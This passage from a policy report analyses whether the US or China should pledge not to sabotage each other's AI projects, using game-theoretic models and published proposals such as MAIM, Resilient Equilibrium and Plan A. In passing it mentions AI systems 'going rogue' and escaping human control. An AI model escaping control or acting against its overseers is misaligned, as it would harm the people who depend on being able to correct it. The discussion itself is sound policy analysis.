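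How much the threat of sabotage speeds up a race also depends on how long an intelligence recursion would take. MIRI's Abecassis has argued that it might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If Abecassis is right, a state is at risk of sabotage until it can start a recursion and fairly safe afterwards, so it has a strong reason to start as early as it can.

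### Hiding the work

A company threatened with sabotage might stop announcing new models, keep its best systems for internal research and train them in data centers rented under other firms' names. These measures would make it harder for saboteurs to find the right target, but they would also hide a dash to build more powerful AI. A rival that couldn't tell whether the company was protecting itself or racing ahead might start its own dash as a precaution.

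The threat also makes it harder for a leading project to convince its rivals that it is holding back. A leading project that fears sabotage has a motive to understate its progress, the kind of misrepresentation Fearon described. Its rivals know this, so they will discount what it says even when it is telling the truth.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that the United States could keep a superintelligence project secret. China could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers, and Soviet spies got key information even from the Manhattan Project. Secrecy might also succeed only in part, which would be dangerous because a rival would see an enormous data center without knowing what was going on inside.

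Katzke and Futerman add that China may decide it has to attack if its spies can't steal the American research that would let it keep up. Measures that keep spies out can therefore bring on the sabotage they were partly meant to prevent.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, so a fast and transparent race might be more stable than a slow one. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. If states sped up because they feared sabotage, they would probably also become more secretive, so the race would have the speed that worries Brundage without the transparency that Kreps's argument depends on.

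### Hardening and dispersing

A government might store copies of its best model on several military bases, each with its own power plant and computers disconnected from outside networks. These measures would slow the project at first, and Katzke and Futerman note that strict security may drive away talented researchers. Strict security may also push a state to concentrate the work in one place, which is easier to guard against spies but easier to destroy in a single attack.

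Once defenses against sabotage are finished, they protect a dash ahead as well as they protect restrained development. Jervis warns that a state with little to fear from a breakdown in cooperation gives others "few hostages for its good behavior," and that its more vulnerable neighbors will arm in response. A rival that could no longer stop a dash by sabotage would have to race harder and rely on its own progress.

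The most dangerous time might be while a country is still building its defenses. If China began moving its AI data centers into mountains, American planners might conclude that they had a year in which an attack would still work. In Powell's terms, the finished bunkers would be a large and sudden shift in power, and Beijing would have no convincing way to promise that it wouldn't use them to protect a rush to get ahead in AI.

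### Preparing to strike

The last response is to prepare an attack. The United States might hide code in the Chinese power grid so that it could shut down AI data centers if China sabotaged American ones. Chinese engineers who found the code couldn't tell whether it was meant for retaliation or for a first strike. They would remove it, so American officials who expected the code to be found soon would have a reason to use it before then.

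Striking first only helps, though, if it stops the other side's attack. Disabling a Chinese data center wouldn't remove Chinese code from American power plants, so the temptation to preempt may be weaker than it was for the armies of 1914. It will grow as AI systems do more of the hacking, because the data centers that house AI projects will then also run the attacks.

Preparing to strike also uses up talent and computing power that could have gone into one's own AI project, but it affects the race mainly through the rival's reaction. A rival that discovers the preparations takes them as proof that an attack is coming, which gives it more reason to speed up, hide its work and strengthen its defenses.

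### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr fears that under MAIM each side would watch the other anxiously, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." In February 2026 he proposed that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, which covers what this report calls prevention. The United States could adopt the commitment as official doctrine and be open about its posture. It could also limit its use of new AI capabilities so that other countries didn't expect it to subjugate them. The two countries might cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

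Mazarr doesn't expect the promise to achieve much on its own, because the two countries trust each other too little. He sees it as a base for further confidence-building and combines it with three other policies. The United States would find out as much as it could about foreign AI programs, including where progress was fastest and who was behind any attack. It would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind. It would also make the whole country more resilient by protecting infrastructure, hardening and dispersing its AI facilities, and preparing to recover from disasters. Mazarr considers resilience the most important of these, and calls the combination Resilient Equilibrium.

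A state preparing to dash for superintelligence would also invest heavily and harden its data centers. Mazarr can recommend these steps because he expects superintelligence to come gradually and unevenly. He thinks biology and strategic decision-making, for example, are too complex for intelligence alone to master quickly. Even when AI makes a discovery, people still have to validate it and manufacture something with it. If he is right, no single moment would let one country dominate the rest, and a well-protected Chinese data center would not greatly threaten the United States.

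On this view, the real danger is a growing number of separate emergencies, such as a terrorist group designing a pathogen or an AI system causing harm on its own. Sabotaging another great power's data centers would do little about most of these. Mazarr also thinks MAIM is based on the wrong lesson from the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. He wants states to keep that ability, with many kinds of retaliation available, so that nobody expects to get away with an attack made possible by superintelligence.

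If progress is sudden, the same plan looks much worse, because the pledge would rule out stopping a dash by force and the hardening would protect the dash. Mazarr accepts that crossing one profound threshold could change how governments see the competition, but argues that resilience would still reduce the shock.

He is also only partly right to hope that better intelligence will calm both sides. It will reassure a government whose rival really is holding back, but a government that learns its rival is rushing ahead may attack sooner. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

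In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller published a related plan, the AGI Rideout strategy. They want a more resilient AI ecosystem, and they want the United States to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it avoids disaster whatever course the race takes. They do not aim to win the race or slow it down. Unlike a pledge, these countermeasures would give a country less to fear from being behind, because it would be confident of coping with a rival's new weapons. Opponents of the hydrogen bomb program thought the United States was in that position.

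### The fear that a pledge leaves in place

Even if a pledge removed the fear of attack, a state might still race for fear of being overtaken. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead. Neither probability would change if China promised never to sabotage anything.

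Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that racing defeats its own purpose. People who favor a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. They argue that if both are true, rivals have a powerful reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system able to overwhelm the world's militaries would also be disastrous if it escaped control, and the rapid progress needed to gain such a lead would make control harder. The few people in charge of the system could also use it against their own country's democracy.

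They conclude that both countries would rather hold back together than race, and they illustrate this with a simple game. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* expects 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so each country needs very little trust in the other.

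That result depends on how bad it is to hold back alone. With their payoffs, a country that holds back alone ends up only slightly worse off than in a race. If the payoff for falling under a rival's control is −20 instead of 0, the country is better off holding back only if it is at least 72% sure that its rival will too. A government that is very afraid of being overtaken therefore needs strong evidence of its rival's restraint. A promise not to sabotage provides none, because it doesn't show how fast the rival is going.

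Anyone who uses this argument to support a pledge faces a further difficulty, because the danger of attack is one of Katzke and Futerman's three reasons not to race. If rivals believed the pledge, that reason would disappear, leaving only the dangers of losing control and of damage to democracy. Katzke and Futerman themselves want states to agree not to build superintelligence and to verify that nobody is building it, since they doubt that any realistic commitment could bind a state when its survival is at stake.

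How much this matters depends on how likely an attack is. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to start such a war to keep its own AGI monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one.

If they are right about the first point, both sides of the debate may be exaggerating. A small risk of war does little to deter a dash and should do little to provoke one, though cyberattacks short of war could still do either. Their second point affects who ought to make the pledge. MAIM is mostly about a country that is behind attacking one that is ahead. But if the winner is the more likely attacker, a country in second place has a reason to dash to finish AGI before the winner decides to stop everyone else. A pledge by the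 leader would address that fear, as long as it still applied after the leader won.

But leaders may not share these estimates. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, emphasizes that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not their beliefs are true. Brundage warns that a state that thought its rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear weapons might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first." A pledge made in calmer times wouldn't change that belief, and the state would be most tempted to break the pledge in this situation.

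### Whether the threat or the race is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja think that critics have blamed MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Governments can't see each other's progress clearly, and a sudden breakthrough could catch them by surprise, so they could launch early or mistaken attacks even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja expect rational states to escalate unless they find some way to cooperate. MAIM's escalation ladder is supposed to make that escalation more orderly.

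States have the means and the motive to sabotage each other whether or not strategists write about it, which is a good reply to the claim that MAIM created the danger. A state that fears a rival's hackers will hide its work even if the rival has no official policy on AI sabotage.

But the reply also limits what MAIM can achieve. If governments' fear of attack depends only on capabilities and motives, announcing a deterrence policy will change as little as renouncing one. Hendrycks and Khoja can't consistently claim that a clear policy can make governments more cautious by changing what they expect, and deny that a badly designed or badly understood one can make them more afraid.

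Mazarr's position seems to have a similar problem. He says the threat to sabotage AI projects isn't credible, but also that it would keep both sides ready to react to the slightest provocation. If nobody believes the threat, it is hard to see why it would frighten anyone.

The two claims are compatible, because it takes a much smaller risk to justify protecting a project than to justify giving it up. If a government thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival will destroy its $100 billion data center, it would be sensible to spend $3 billion on defenses that remove the risk. But a 5% risk would hardly persuade the same government to abandon a project that it thought would decide its survival. A weak threat could therefore lead states to hide, protect and speed up their projects without leading any of them to hold back.

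## What a pledge would take away, and from whom

A pledge works only by changing what rivals expect, so its effect depends on how much they believe it. It takes a much higher chance of sabotage to make a state give up a dash than to make it protect its project. A pledge that rivals only partly believe may therefore end their restraint while leaving them afraid of sabotage.

### Three degrees of belief

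Suppose Beijing would hide and harden its AI projects if it saw more than a 5% chance of American sabotage, and would decide against rushing ahead if it saw more than a 50% chance. It now puts the chance at 60%, so it is hiding its work and not rushing ahead. Washington then promises never to sabotage a Chinese project.

If Beijing doesn't believe the pledge at all, its estimate stays at 60%, and both the check on a dash and the fear of attack remain.

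If Beijing half believes the promise, its estimate of the chance of sabotage might fall to 30%. That is too low to deter a dash but far too high for Beijing to relax, so it would dash in secret, behind strong defenses. For anyone worried about reckless racing, this is worse than if Beijing believed the promise completely or not at all.

If Beijing fully believes the pledge, it will expect almost no sabotage. It will no longer need to hide from saboteurs or finish before they act, but the threat of sabotage will no longer hold it back either. Whether it races ahead will depend on how much it fears being overtaken and what other reasons it has for caution.

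All this assumes that the threat of sabotage was restraining Beijing. If Beijing had initially put the chance of sabotage at 20%, it would have been willing to dash anyway. A promise it half believed might lower that estimate to 10%, which would make no difference, and one it fully believed would remove its fear of sabotage without making it any less restrained.

Beijing may also trust Washington to leave an ordinary commercial project alone, since Washington would lose little by keeping its promise, but doubt that Washington would refrain from sabotage during an intelligence recursion. The pledge would then reassure China while it held back and still leave it afraid to race ahead. This would be an excellent result, but Washington could hardly count on Beijing to doubt the pledge only where doubt was useful. It would be safer to promise openly to spare restrained projects and say nothing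 about the rest.

### What it takes to be believed

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival ("trampling"), even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. Their promise addresses a rival's fear of being overtaken rather than the fear of attack that a non-sabotage pledge addresses. In both cases the rival has to ask why a state would keep its word once it had a strong reason to break it.

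Private diplomatic assurances are what game theorists call cheap talk. A state gives up nothing by making them, so one that planned to break them would offer them just as readily. Patell and Guest still see some use in them, because officials who repeat the same position for years provide weak evidence of what their government wants. Regular talks also help a government find out whether anyone believes it.

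Stronger promises require some sacrifice. Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek, which could apply to a non-sabotage pledge as follows.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Possible example for a non-sabotage pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public vow that would embarrass the government if it broke it |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | An expensive program to help the rival secure its data centers |
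| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Yearly funding for a joint center that investigates AI incidents |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | AI chips held in a neutral country |

Sunk and installment costs are nearly useless for making a promise not to harm others credible. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war, because it would lose its chance to dominate if war came, so it will spend as much as a peaceful state would to prevent one. The same applies to sabotage. A government planning to sabotage a rival wants the rival to lower its guard, so its willingness to spend money on seeming harmless proves little.

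A state can make a promise credible by tying its hands, if the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough. In Patell and Guest's model, a state that could gain *V* by exploiting its rival keeps its promise only if the penalty is at least *V*. The rival doesn't need to know whether the state is peaceful or aggressive, because a penalty that large makes even an aggressive state keep its promise.

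Ordinary penalties may all be too small, a difficulty Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country after superintelligence had transformed its economy, and a country that dominated all others could ignore their disapproval.

This problem is less serious when the country pledging not to sabotage is the one falling behind, because it still needs trade and allies, and others can still punish it. But its incentive to break the pledge grows as its rival approaches superintelligence, so a penalty that was enough to deter it earlier may not be enough later.

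Patell and Guest's model also describes the country that fears being trampled, and a small extension of it shows how a pledge by that country could affect its decision to attack. Suppose a preventive attack would do the country 20 units of harm and being trampled would do it 100. If an attack is sure to stop the leader, it is worthwhile once the chance of being trampled exceeds 20/100, or 20%. If the country has promised not to attack, and breaking the promise would add 10 units of harm, that threshold rises to 30%.

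Covert sabotage harms the attacker much less than war does. If the country loses only 2 from sabotage, it will attack once the chance of being trampled exceeds 2%. The same penalty for breaking a pledge would raise that limit to 12%, but only if the country expected to be identified as the saboteur. Otherwise the limit would stay at 2%, the same as without a pledge.

Breaches of a non-sabotage pledge are therefore harder to attribute than breaches of a promise not to trample anyone, because a country would almost certainly notice being trampled. Voters can't punish sabotage they never hear about, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary anyway, especially if the United States benefited.

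Their proposal that Congress narrow the exceptions to covert-action reporting would help here, because more people could then object to secret sabotage or leak it. American law normally requires the president to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it starts, but the exceptions allow the president to tell only eight senior members, or to delay telling anyone. Beijing couldn't offer an equivalent reform, because no independent legislature supervises its intelligence services.

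A pledge might be more persuasive if it were backed by a reducible cost, meaning one that the country could recover by keeping its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. The chips would be good collateral for a country that was behind, because losing them would hurt it most. But someone would have to decide whether a ruined training run in the other country was caused by sabotage or a bug, and a country that wanted its rival to lose the chips could fake an attack on itself.

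Patell and Guest's other main difficulty, the type-shift problem, is that a government's intentions can change. A president who sincerely renounced sabotage might lose the next election, or reconsider when a rival seemed months from superintelligence. The problem applies fully to a non-sabotage pledge, but it matters less if the pledge only has to last a few years, until the balance between the two countries is clearer.

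They also consider ways to make trampling impossible, such as building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Nothing similar would work for sabotage, because spies in a rival's network can also do damage, and no country will dismiss all its spies to prove that it has no saboteurs.

Their most encouraging finding is that a promise needn't be fully convincing to prevent a war. Rivals may already doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them, so a little more reassurance could keep them from attacking. But persuading a state to stop hiding its projects takes much more reassurance. A moderately credible non-sabotage pledge could therefore prevent some rash decisions and still leave most of the secrecy in place.

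### Leaders and laggards

A unilateral pledge loosens the restraint on the other country. If the United States renounced sabotage, China would no longer face the American threat, and the same applies in reverse. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, mutual threats of sabotage create stability only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. If only one side is still willing to use sabotage, that side can race ahead without fearing sabotage itself.

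How much a pledge matters depends on who is ahead. Suppose the leader could finish in 12 months by skipping extra safety tests, but would rather spend nine more months on them and finish in 21. Its rival is six months behind and could finish in 18 months by skipping the tests. Sabotage by either one has an even chance of delaying the other by eight months.

If both dash and neither sabotages the other, the leader wins by six months. If only the laggard uses sabotage, it has a 50% chance of pushing the leader back to month 20, two months after the laggard finishes. The laggard's threat therefore cuts the leader's chance of winning from 100% to 50%. If the laggard credibly pledged not to use sabotage, it would restore that chance to 100% and give up its main way of influencing the leader.

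A leader that is dashing would give up much less, because it expects to win without sabotage. It would mainly lose a way to retaliate if the laggard attacked first.

A leader that wants to be careful has more to lose from a pledge. If it takes 21 months, a laggard that dashes will finish first, in month 18, unless sabotage delays the laggard to month 26. Without sabotage, the leader can be sure of finishing first only if it keeps its tests under six months. Its pledge could therefore encourage the laggard to dash and make the leader hurry too.

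The example probably overstates the laggard's leverage if the laggard learns from the leader. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States also slows China. If sabotage that delayed the leader by eight months also delayed the laggard by four, the leader would finish in month 20 and the laggard in month 22, so the race would be slower but the leader would still win.

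A Chinese pledge would remove more of the check on racing than an American one, because the United States is ahead and has the better chance of winning a race to superintelligence. An American pledge would lift a threat that may not be restraining China much now, since Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on such a race. Washington could also keep restricting chip sales after making a pledge.

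American strategists nevertheless value the option. Stokes proposed an exercise on when the United States might intervene against China, which makes little sense unless the country in the lead can fear losing it. Burdette and Demelash suggest that the leading country might also want to attack to keep its monopoly after it wins. China would then care a great deal whether an American pledge still applied after the race ended.

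A laggard that understood this probably wouldn't pledge without getting something in return. Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, has proposed a deal called Plan A, in which the United States and China slow AI development together and audit each other's data centers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that China would have an extra reason to accept, because it is behind and an "enforced tie" would improve its position. Beijing could reasonably offer to renounce sabotage as part of such a deal. If it renounced sabotage without a deal, it would be trusting the leader not to take advantage.

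### How much to renounce

States could promise not to attack each other's AI projects with bombs or missiles, while making no promise about cyberattacks and other covert sabotage. This pledge would be easier to believe than a broader one, because nobody could bomb a large data center without the victim noticing. It would also give up only the part of the threat that rivals find hardest to believe anyway.

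Both countries have selfish reasons to avoid a war, which makes the promise even easier to trust. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points to the 2024 statements by Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each leader thought this was good policy and said so at the same meeting, without making it depend on the other's agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander want current AI talks to stick to technical risks rather than arms control, but the same method would suit a promise not to bomb data centers.

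Patell and Guest's discussion of weapons that enforce their own limits also supports narrow promises. A missile could be built to disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, which would only require tracking its own location. A weapon built never to strike first would have to detect who had started the fight, and both sides would have reasons to feed it false information.

But a promise to give up only physical strikes would leave much of the fear in place. Beijing would have less reason to put its data centers in bunkers, which might calm American planners, but it would still have to hide its work from hackers.

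The closer the race, the more of the check on a dash would remain. Suppose a cyberattack alone would delay the leader in the example by three months. The leader would finish its dash in month 15, still three months ahead of the laggard, so the laggard could no longer deter the dash. If the initial lead were only two months, the same cyberattack would let the laggard win.

This remaining check would disappear if better security left missiles as the only way to stop a dash, which is what worries Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. A state that had renounced missiles would then have no credible threat left, even though it had never promised to give up sabotage altogether.

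Renouncing all sabotage would address the hackers too, but it would be very hard to verify. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that an agreement whose violations nobody can detect constrains the side that keeps it and gives the other side an advantage. Even if both governments kept the pledge, an unexplained failure at a data center could convince one that the other had cheated.

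The narrow pledge therefore does most to prevent a war, while the broad one could do more to reduce secrecy if rivals believed it. Neither is clearly better at preventing a dash. A government that mainly feared war could start by renouncing physical strikes and wait for better ways of investigating cyberattacks before promising more.

### Fear of accidents

A state that didn't fear sabotage might still hold back because it was afraid of losing control of its own AI. Kokotajlo contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which rarely endanger the country that owns them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard, and the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence can exceed the benefit of winning. When it does, a country could prefer to pause for selfish reasons alone.

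In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out how large the danger has to be. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh designed the model for companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

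Suppose each year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 40% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 30%, safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development, and the risk is constant once AI is ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then imply that the firms can't sustain a safe pace together if that risk is below 5% a year. If it is at least 20%, they can, even when each hides its newest systems from the other for a long time. Between those figures, whether they can depends on how quickly hidden progress is discovered.

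Even at 20%, a firm that can't see its rival's newest systems may race if it expects the rival to race. Firms in the model also earn only higher or lower profits, and none can win a final victory. A government that expected the winner to dominate the world would have more to gain by going ahead, so it might accept a much greater risk.

Fear of accidents also restrains the leader more than the follower. The danger in the model comes from the most advanced AI, so a follower adds no risk until it catches up. Fudenberg and Koh find that the leader may stop and wait for safety research while the follower keeps racing. With the United States currently ahead, fear of accidents could partly replace a Chinese threat to sabotage an American dash, but it would do little to replace an American threat to sabotage a Chinese dash until China had nearly caught up.

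People in the industry seem to take the danger seriously. Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that leaders of several rival companies supported him. The Center for American Progress argued that recent incidents of AI going rogue made it urgent for the US and Chinese governments to discuss the loss of human control. But it is much easier for a company to support a slowdown in public than to slow down while a rival continues.

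### Regulation at home

Governments could also restrain their own developers. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its companies first and then invite China to match it. He suggests, for example, requiring companies to reserve 80% of their computing power for customers, leaving 20% for research. That would make it harder for a company to devote all its computing power to an intelligence recursion, and if China does depend on American progress, it would slow China as well.

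Government rules could work well against a reckless rush that companies drifted into while competing with each other. They would be a poor substitute for the threat of sabotage if the government itself decided to rush, because it could suspend them. Rules that took a long public process to change would at least delay the government and might alert other countries.

### Retaliation and agreed vulnerability

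Mazarr wants states to preserve their ability to retaliate after an attack as a check. It doesn't depend on spotting a dash in time, because a state has to respond only when a rival uses its superintelligence to attack. Patell and Guest note that a country doesn't have a decisive advantage until it can reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a bearable level, which would require several difficult technical achievements. If governments expect their rivals' nuclear forces to survive, they have less to gain by dashing and less to fear from someone else's dash.

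However, retaliation does not stop a reckless project from losing control of its AI. It also fails if the winner can disarm everyone else, which is the outcome that most worries MAIM's supporters.

The closest substitute for the threat of sabotage would be an agreement that let each country disable the other's AI. Under Plan A, the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and its chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted messages. China's data centers would be in Canada and would depend on American messages. If one country broke the deal, the other could stop sending messages and destroy the violator's data centers without attacking its homeland. A non-sabotage pledge would need an exception for these measures.

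Kokotajlo wants such a mechanism because chips will keep accumulating during a slowdown, so a dash that began after the deal collapsed would go much faster than one today. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that detecting a violation within a few days might still be too slow. By then the cheating country might have finished its intelligence explosion, or copied its AI and research out of the data centers it would lose.

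The two countries would also need years to build and fill data centers abroad. Until then, if they renounced sabotage, they would have to rely on retaliation, their own regulations and the fear of accidents.

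## A worked model of racing with and without the threat

A non-sabotage pledge could remove a check on a dash, remove a reason for one, or leave the decision unchanged. A small model, made for this report with invented numbers, shows what each result depends on. In the model, one state chooses between a dash and restrained development, and a single rival may sabotage its project.

### The state's choice

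Undisturbed restraint counts as zero, and the model measures everything else against that.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *G* | Value of an undisturbed dash, net of the risk of accidents |
| *L* | Loss from successful sabotage |
| *d* | Chance that the rival detects a dash in time |
| *f* | Chance that the rival raises a false alarm over a restrained project |
| *t* | Chance that the rival acts on an alarm |
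| *s* | Chance that its sabotage succeeds |

*G* is positive if the state thinks the prize outweighs the danger of losing control of its AI, and negative if it thinks the reverse. Failed sabotage carries no penalty.

A dash fails if the rival notices it, acts and succeeds, which has probability *dts*. The state then loses *L* and also misses the *G* it hoped for, so a dash is worth

*G* − *dts*(*G* + *L*).

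A restrained state has no *G* to miss, but a false alarm can still cost it *L*, so restraint is worth −*ftsL*. Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of dashing:

*A* = *G* − *ts*[*d*(*G* + *L*) − *fL*].

The state dashes when *A* is positive. Four parameters represent most of the premises behind MAIM: rivals can see a dash (*d*), they can disrupt it (*s*), the state expects them to disrupt it (*t*), and rivals leave restrained projects alone (a low *f*).

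The threat discourages a dash only if *d*(*G* + *L*) exceeds *fL*. If *G* is 60 and *L* is 40, *d* must be more than 0.4 times *f*. The threat then favors restraint even if the rival is somewhat less likely to detect a real dash than to imagine one, because a dasher has more to lose. If *G* is negative, *d* must be larger than *f*.

### Three cases

Suppose a pledge cuts *t* from 0.9 to 0.1. *t* stays above zero because the state has some doubt that the rival will keep the pledge. In every case, *s* is 0.9 and *L* is 40.

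| Case | *G* | *d* | *f* | *A* under the threat | *A* after the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −1.56 | 53.16 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 22.74 | 55.86 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.88 | −0.90 |

In the first case, the rival would spot most dashes and rarely make a mistake. The state holds back under the threat and dashes after the pledge, so the pledge removes a check that was working.

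The check only just works, though, because the state holds back only if it puts *t*, the chance that the rival would act, above about 0.88. At 0.85, it would dash. Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible at all. If he is right, a *t* of 0.9 is far too high and there was no check for the pledge to remove. The check would also fail if false alarms were more common. If *f* were 0.3 instead of 0.1, *A* would be 4.92 and the state would dash despite the threat.

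In the second case the rival has only an even chance of noticing a dash, and the state dashes with or without the pledge. A stronger threat wouldn't deter it, because *A* would still be 14 even if the rival were certain to act and succeed. But the pledge does cut the rival's chance of wrecking the dash from about 40% to 4.5%, which someone who wanted dashes stopped by any means would count as a loss.

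In the third case, the state would slightly prefer restraint if nobody interfered. But its restrained project is exposed to sabotage, perhaps because it runs in well-known data centers and sells to millions of customers, whereas its dash would be hidden. Under the threat, restraint is worth −12.96 and a dash −5.08, so the state dashes to escape sabotage. The pledge removes this reason to race. Restraint is then worth −1.44 and a dash −2.34, so the state holds back.

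The state could also hide its restrained project. If hiding cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 without any loss, hidden restraint would be worth −3.24, which is better than a hidden dash. The third case therefore depends on how much is lost by working in secret. If the loss is more than about 1.8, the state still prefers the dash. The loss may be large for a company that has to sell its models openly.

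A pledge also has to be much more convincing to change the state's behavior in the third case than in the first. In the third case, the state stops dashing only if it estimates *t* to be below about 0.18, while in the first it abandons restraint once its estimate falls below about 0.88.

### When outsiders don't know the stakes

So far the state either dashes or doesn't, but *p*(threat) and *p*(pledge) are probabilities. One way to get probabilities is to assume that outsiders don't know *G*, how much the state values winning, and think it is equally likely to be anywhere between −20 and 80. The probability of a dash is then the share of that range in which *A* is positive.

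| Visibility | *p*(threat) | *p*(pledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Good (*d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1) | 16% | 77% |
| Middling (*d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1) | 58% | 78% |
| Bad (*d* = 0.1, *f* = 0.4) | 91% | 81% |

Visibility greatly affects the chance of a dash while the threat is in place, but it matters very little after the pledge, because hardly anyone then acts on what they see. The pledge raises the chance of a dash sharply if visibility is good and lowers it modestly if visibility is bad.

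The result also depends on the range of *G*. Governments might fear accidents almost as much as they want to win, so that *G* lies between −20 and 20. The pledge would then lower the chance of a dash from 76% to 53% when visibility is bad, but raise it from zero to 43% when visibility is good.

If the state fully believed the pledge, *t* would be zero and *A* would equal *G*. The state would then dash if *G* were positive and hold back if *G* were negative. So if the pledge changes what the state does, it removes a check on racing when *G* is positive and a cause of racing when *G* is negative. Anyone who thinks the threat is driving states to dash must therefore believe that those states would prefer to hold back without it.

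### What the model omits

The model's biggest omission is the rival's own choice to dash. In the model, undisturbed restraint is worth zero, but it is worth much less if the rival is about to win. A rival that has renounced sabotage may be more inclined to dash, because it has given up a way of stopping the state. The pledge's benefit in the third case is very fragile, since the state would dash despite the pledge if the rival's greater inclination to dash raised *G* from −2 to −1.

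In the model, sabotage also ends a dash, although real sabotage may only delay one. If a successful attack destroyed only half of *G*, *A* in the first case would be 17.88, and the threat would no longer deter a dash.

The probabilities are also not independent, since a government that tightened security would lower both *d* and *s*. In the first case, lowering *s* from 0.9 to 0.8 is enough by itself to make a dash worthwhile.

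Failed sabotage carries no penalty in the model, so the model can't represent a botched attack that starts a war. That risk may be the best reason to want a pledge. It also leaves out preemptive attacks and the possibility that a pledge would lead states to hide less, which would improve visibility.

### When both countries can dash

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the rival's choice as well. Two countries simultaneously choose a baseline or an accelerated strategy for developing AGI, and exactly one gets it first. Accelerating means giving less priority to reducing risk, so it is close to a dash.

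The winner's payoff is *W*. The runner-up's payoff, *R*, is smaller but still positive because the runner-up can adopt the technology later. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious one wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons in the wrong hands and war between great powers.

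A country whose rival is cautious gains

(0.5 − *x*)(*W* − *R*) − *c*

by accelerating. If this is positive, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. For example, let *W* be 100, *R* be 20 and *x* be 0.25. Accelerating alone then improves a country's prospects by 20 before the shared cost. If *c* is 10, both accelerate and each can expect 50, although they could have had 60 each by holding back.

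If *c* is 30, accelerating against a cautious rival loses 10. The countries are now in a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one where both hold back and one where both accelerate. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will lose *c* either way, so it gains 20 by accelerating too, however large *c* is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds much the same in its own model, where waiting doesn't make a global catastrophe less likely, so even an extremely severe disaster doesn't delay anyone.

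If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, its own acceleration adds the shared cost *c* only in that case, so accelerating gains it 20 − *qc* on average. When *c* is 30, the country needs to be at least 67% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Katzke and Futerman also see the race as a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma, but the threshold in their example is only 11%.

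### Adding sabotage to the game

Neither country in this game can sabotage the other, but it isn't hard to add. Suppose each threatens the other, and successful sabotage lowers the victim's chance of coming first by 25 percentage points, which is what it would gain by accelerating alone. With the same numbers as before, the gain from accelerating, before the shared cost, changes from 20 to

20[1 − *ts*(*d* − *f*)].

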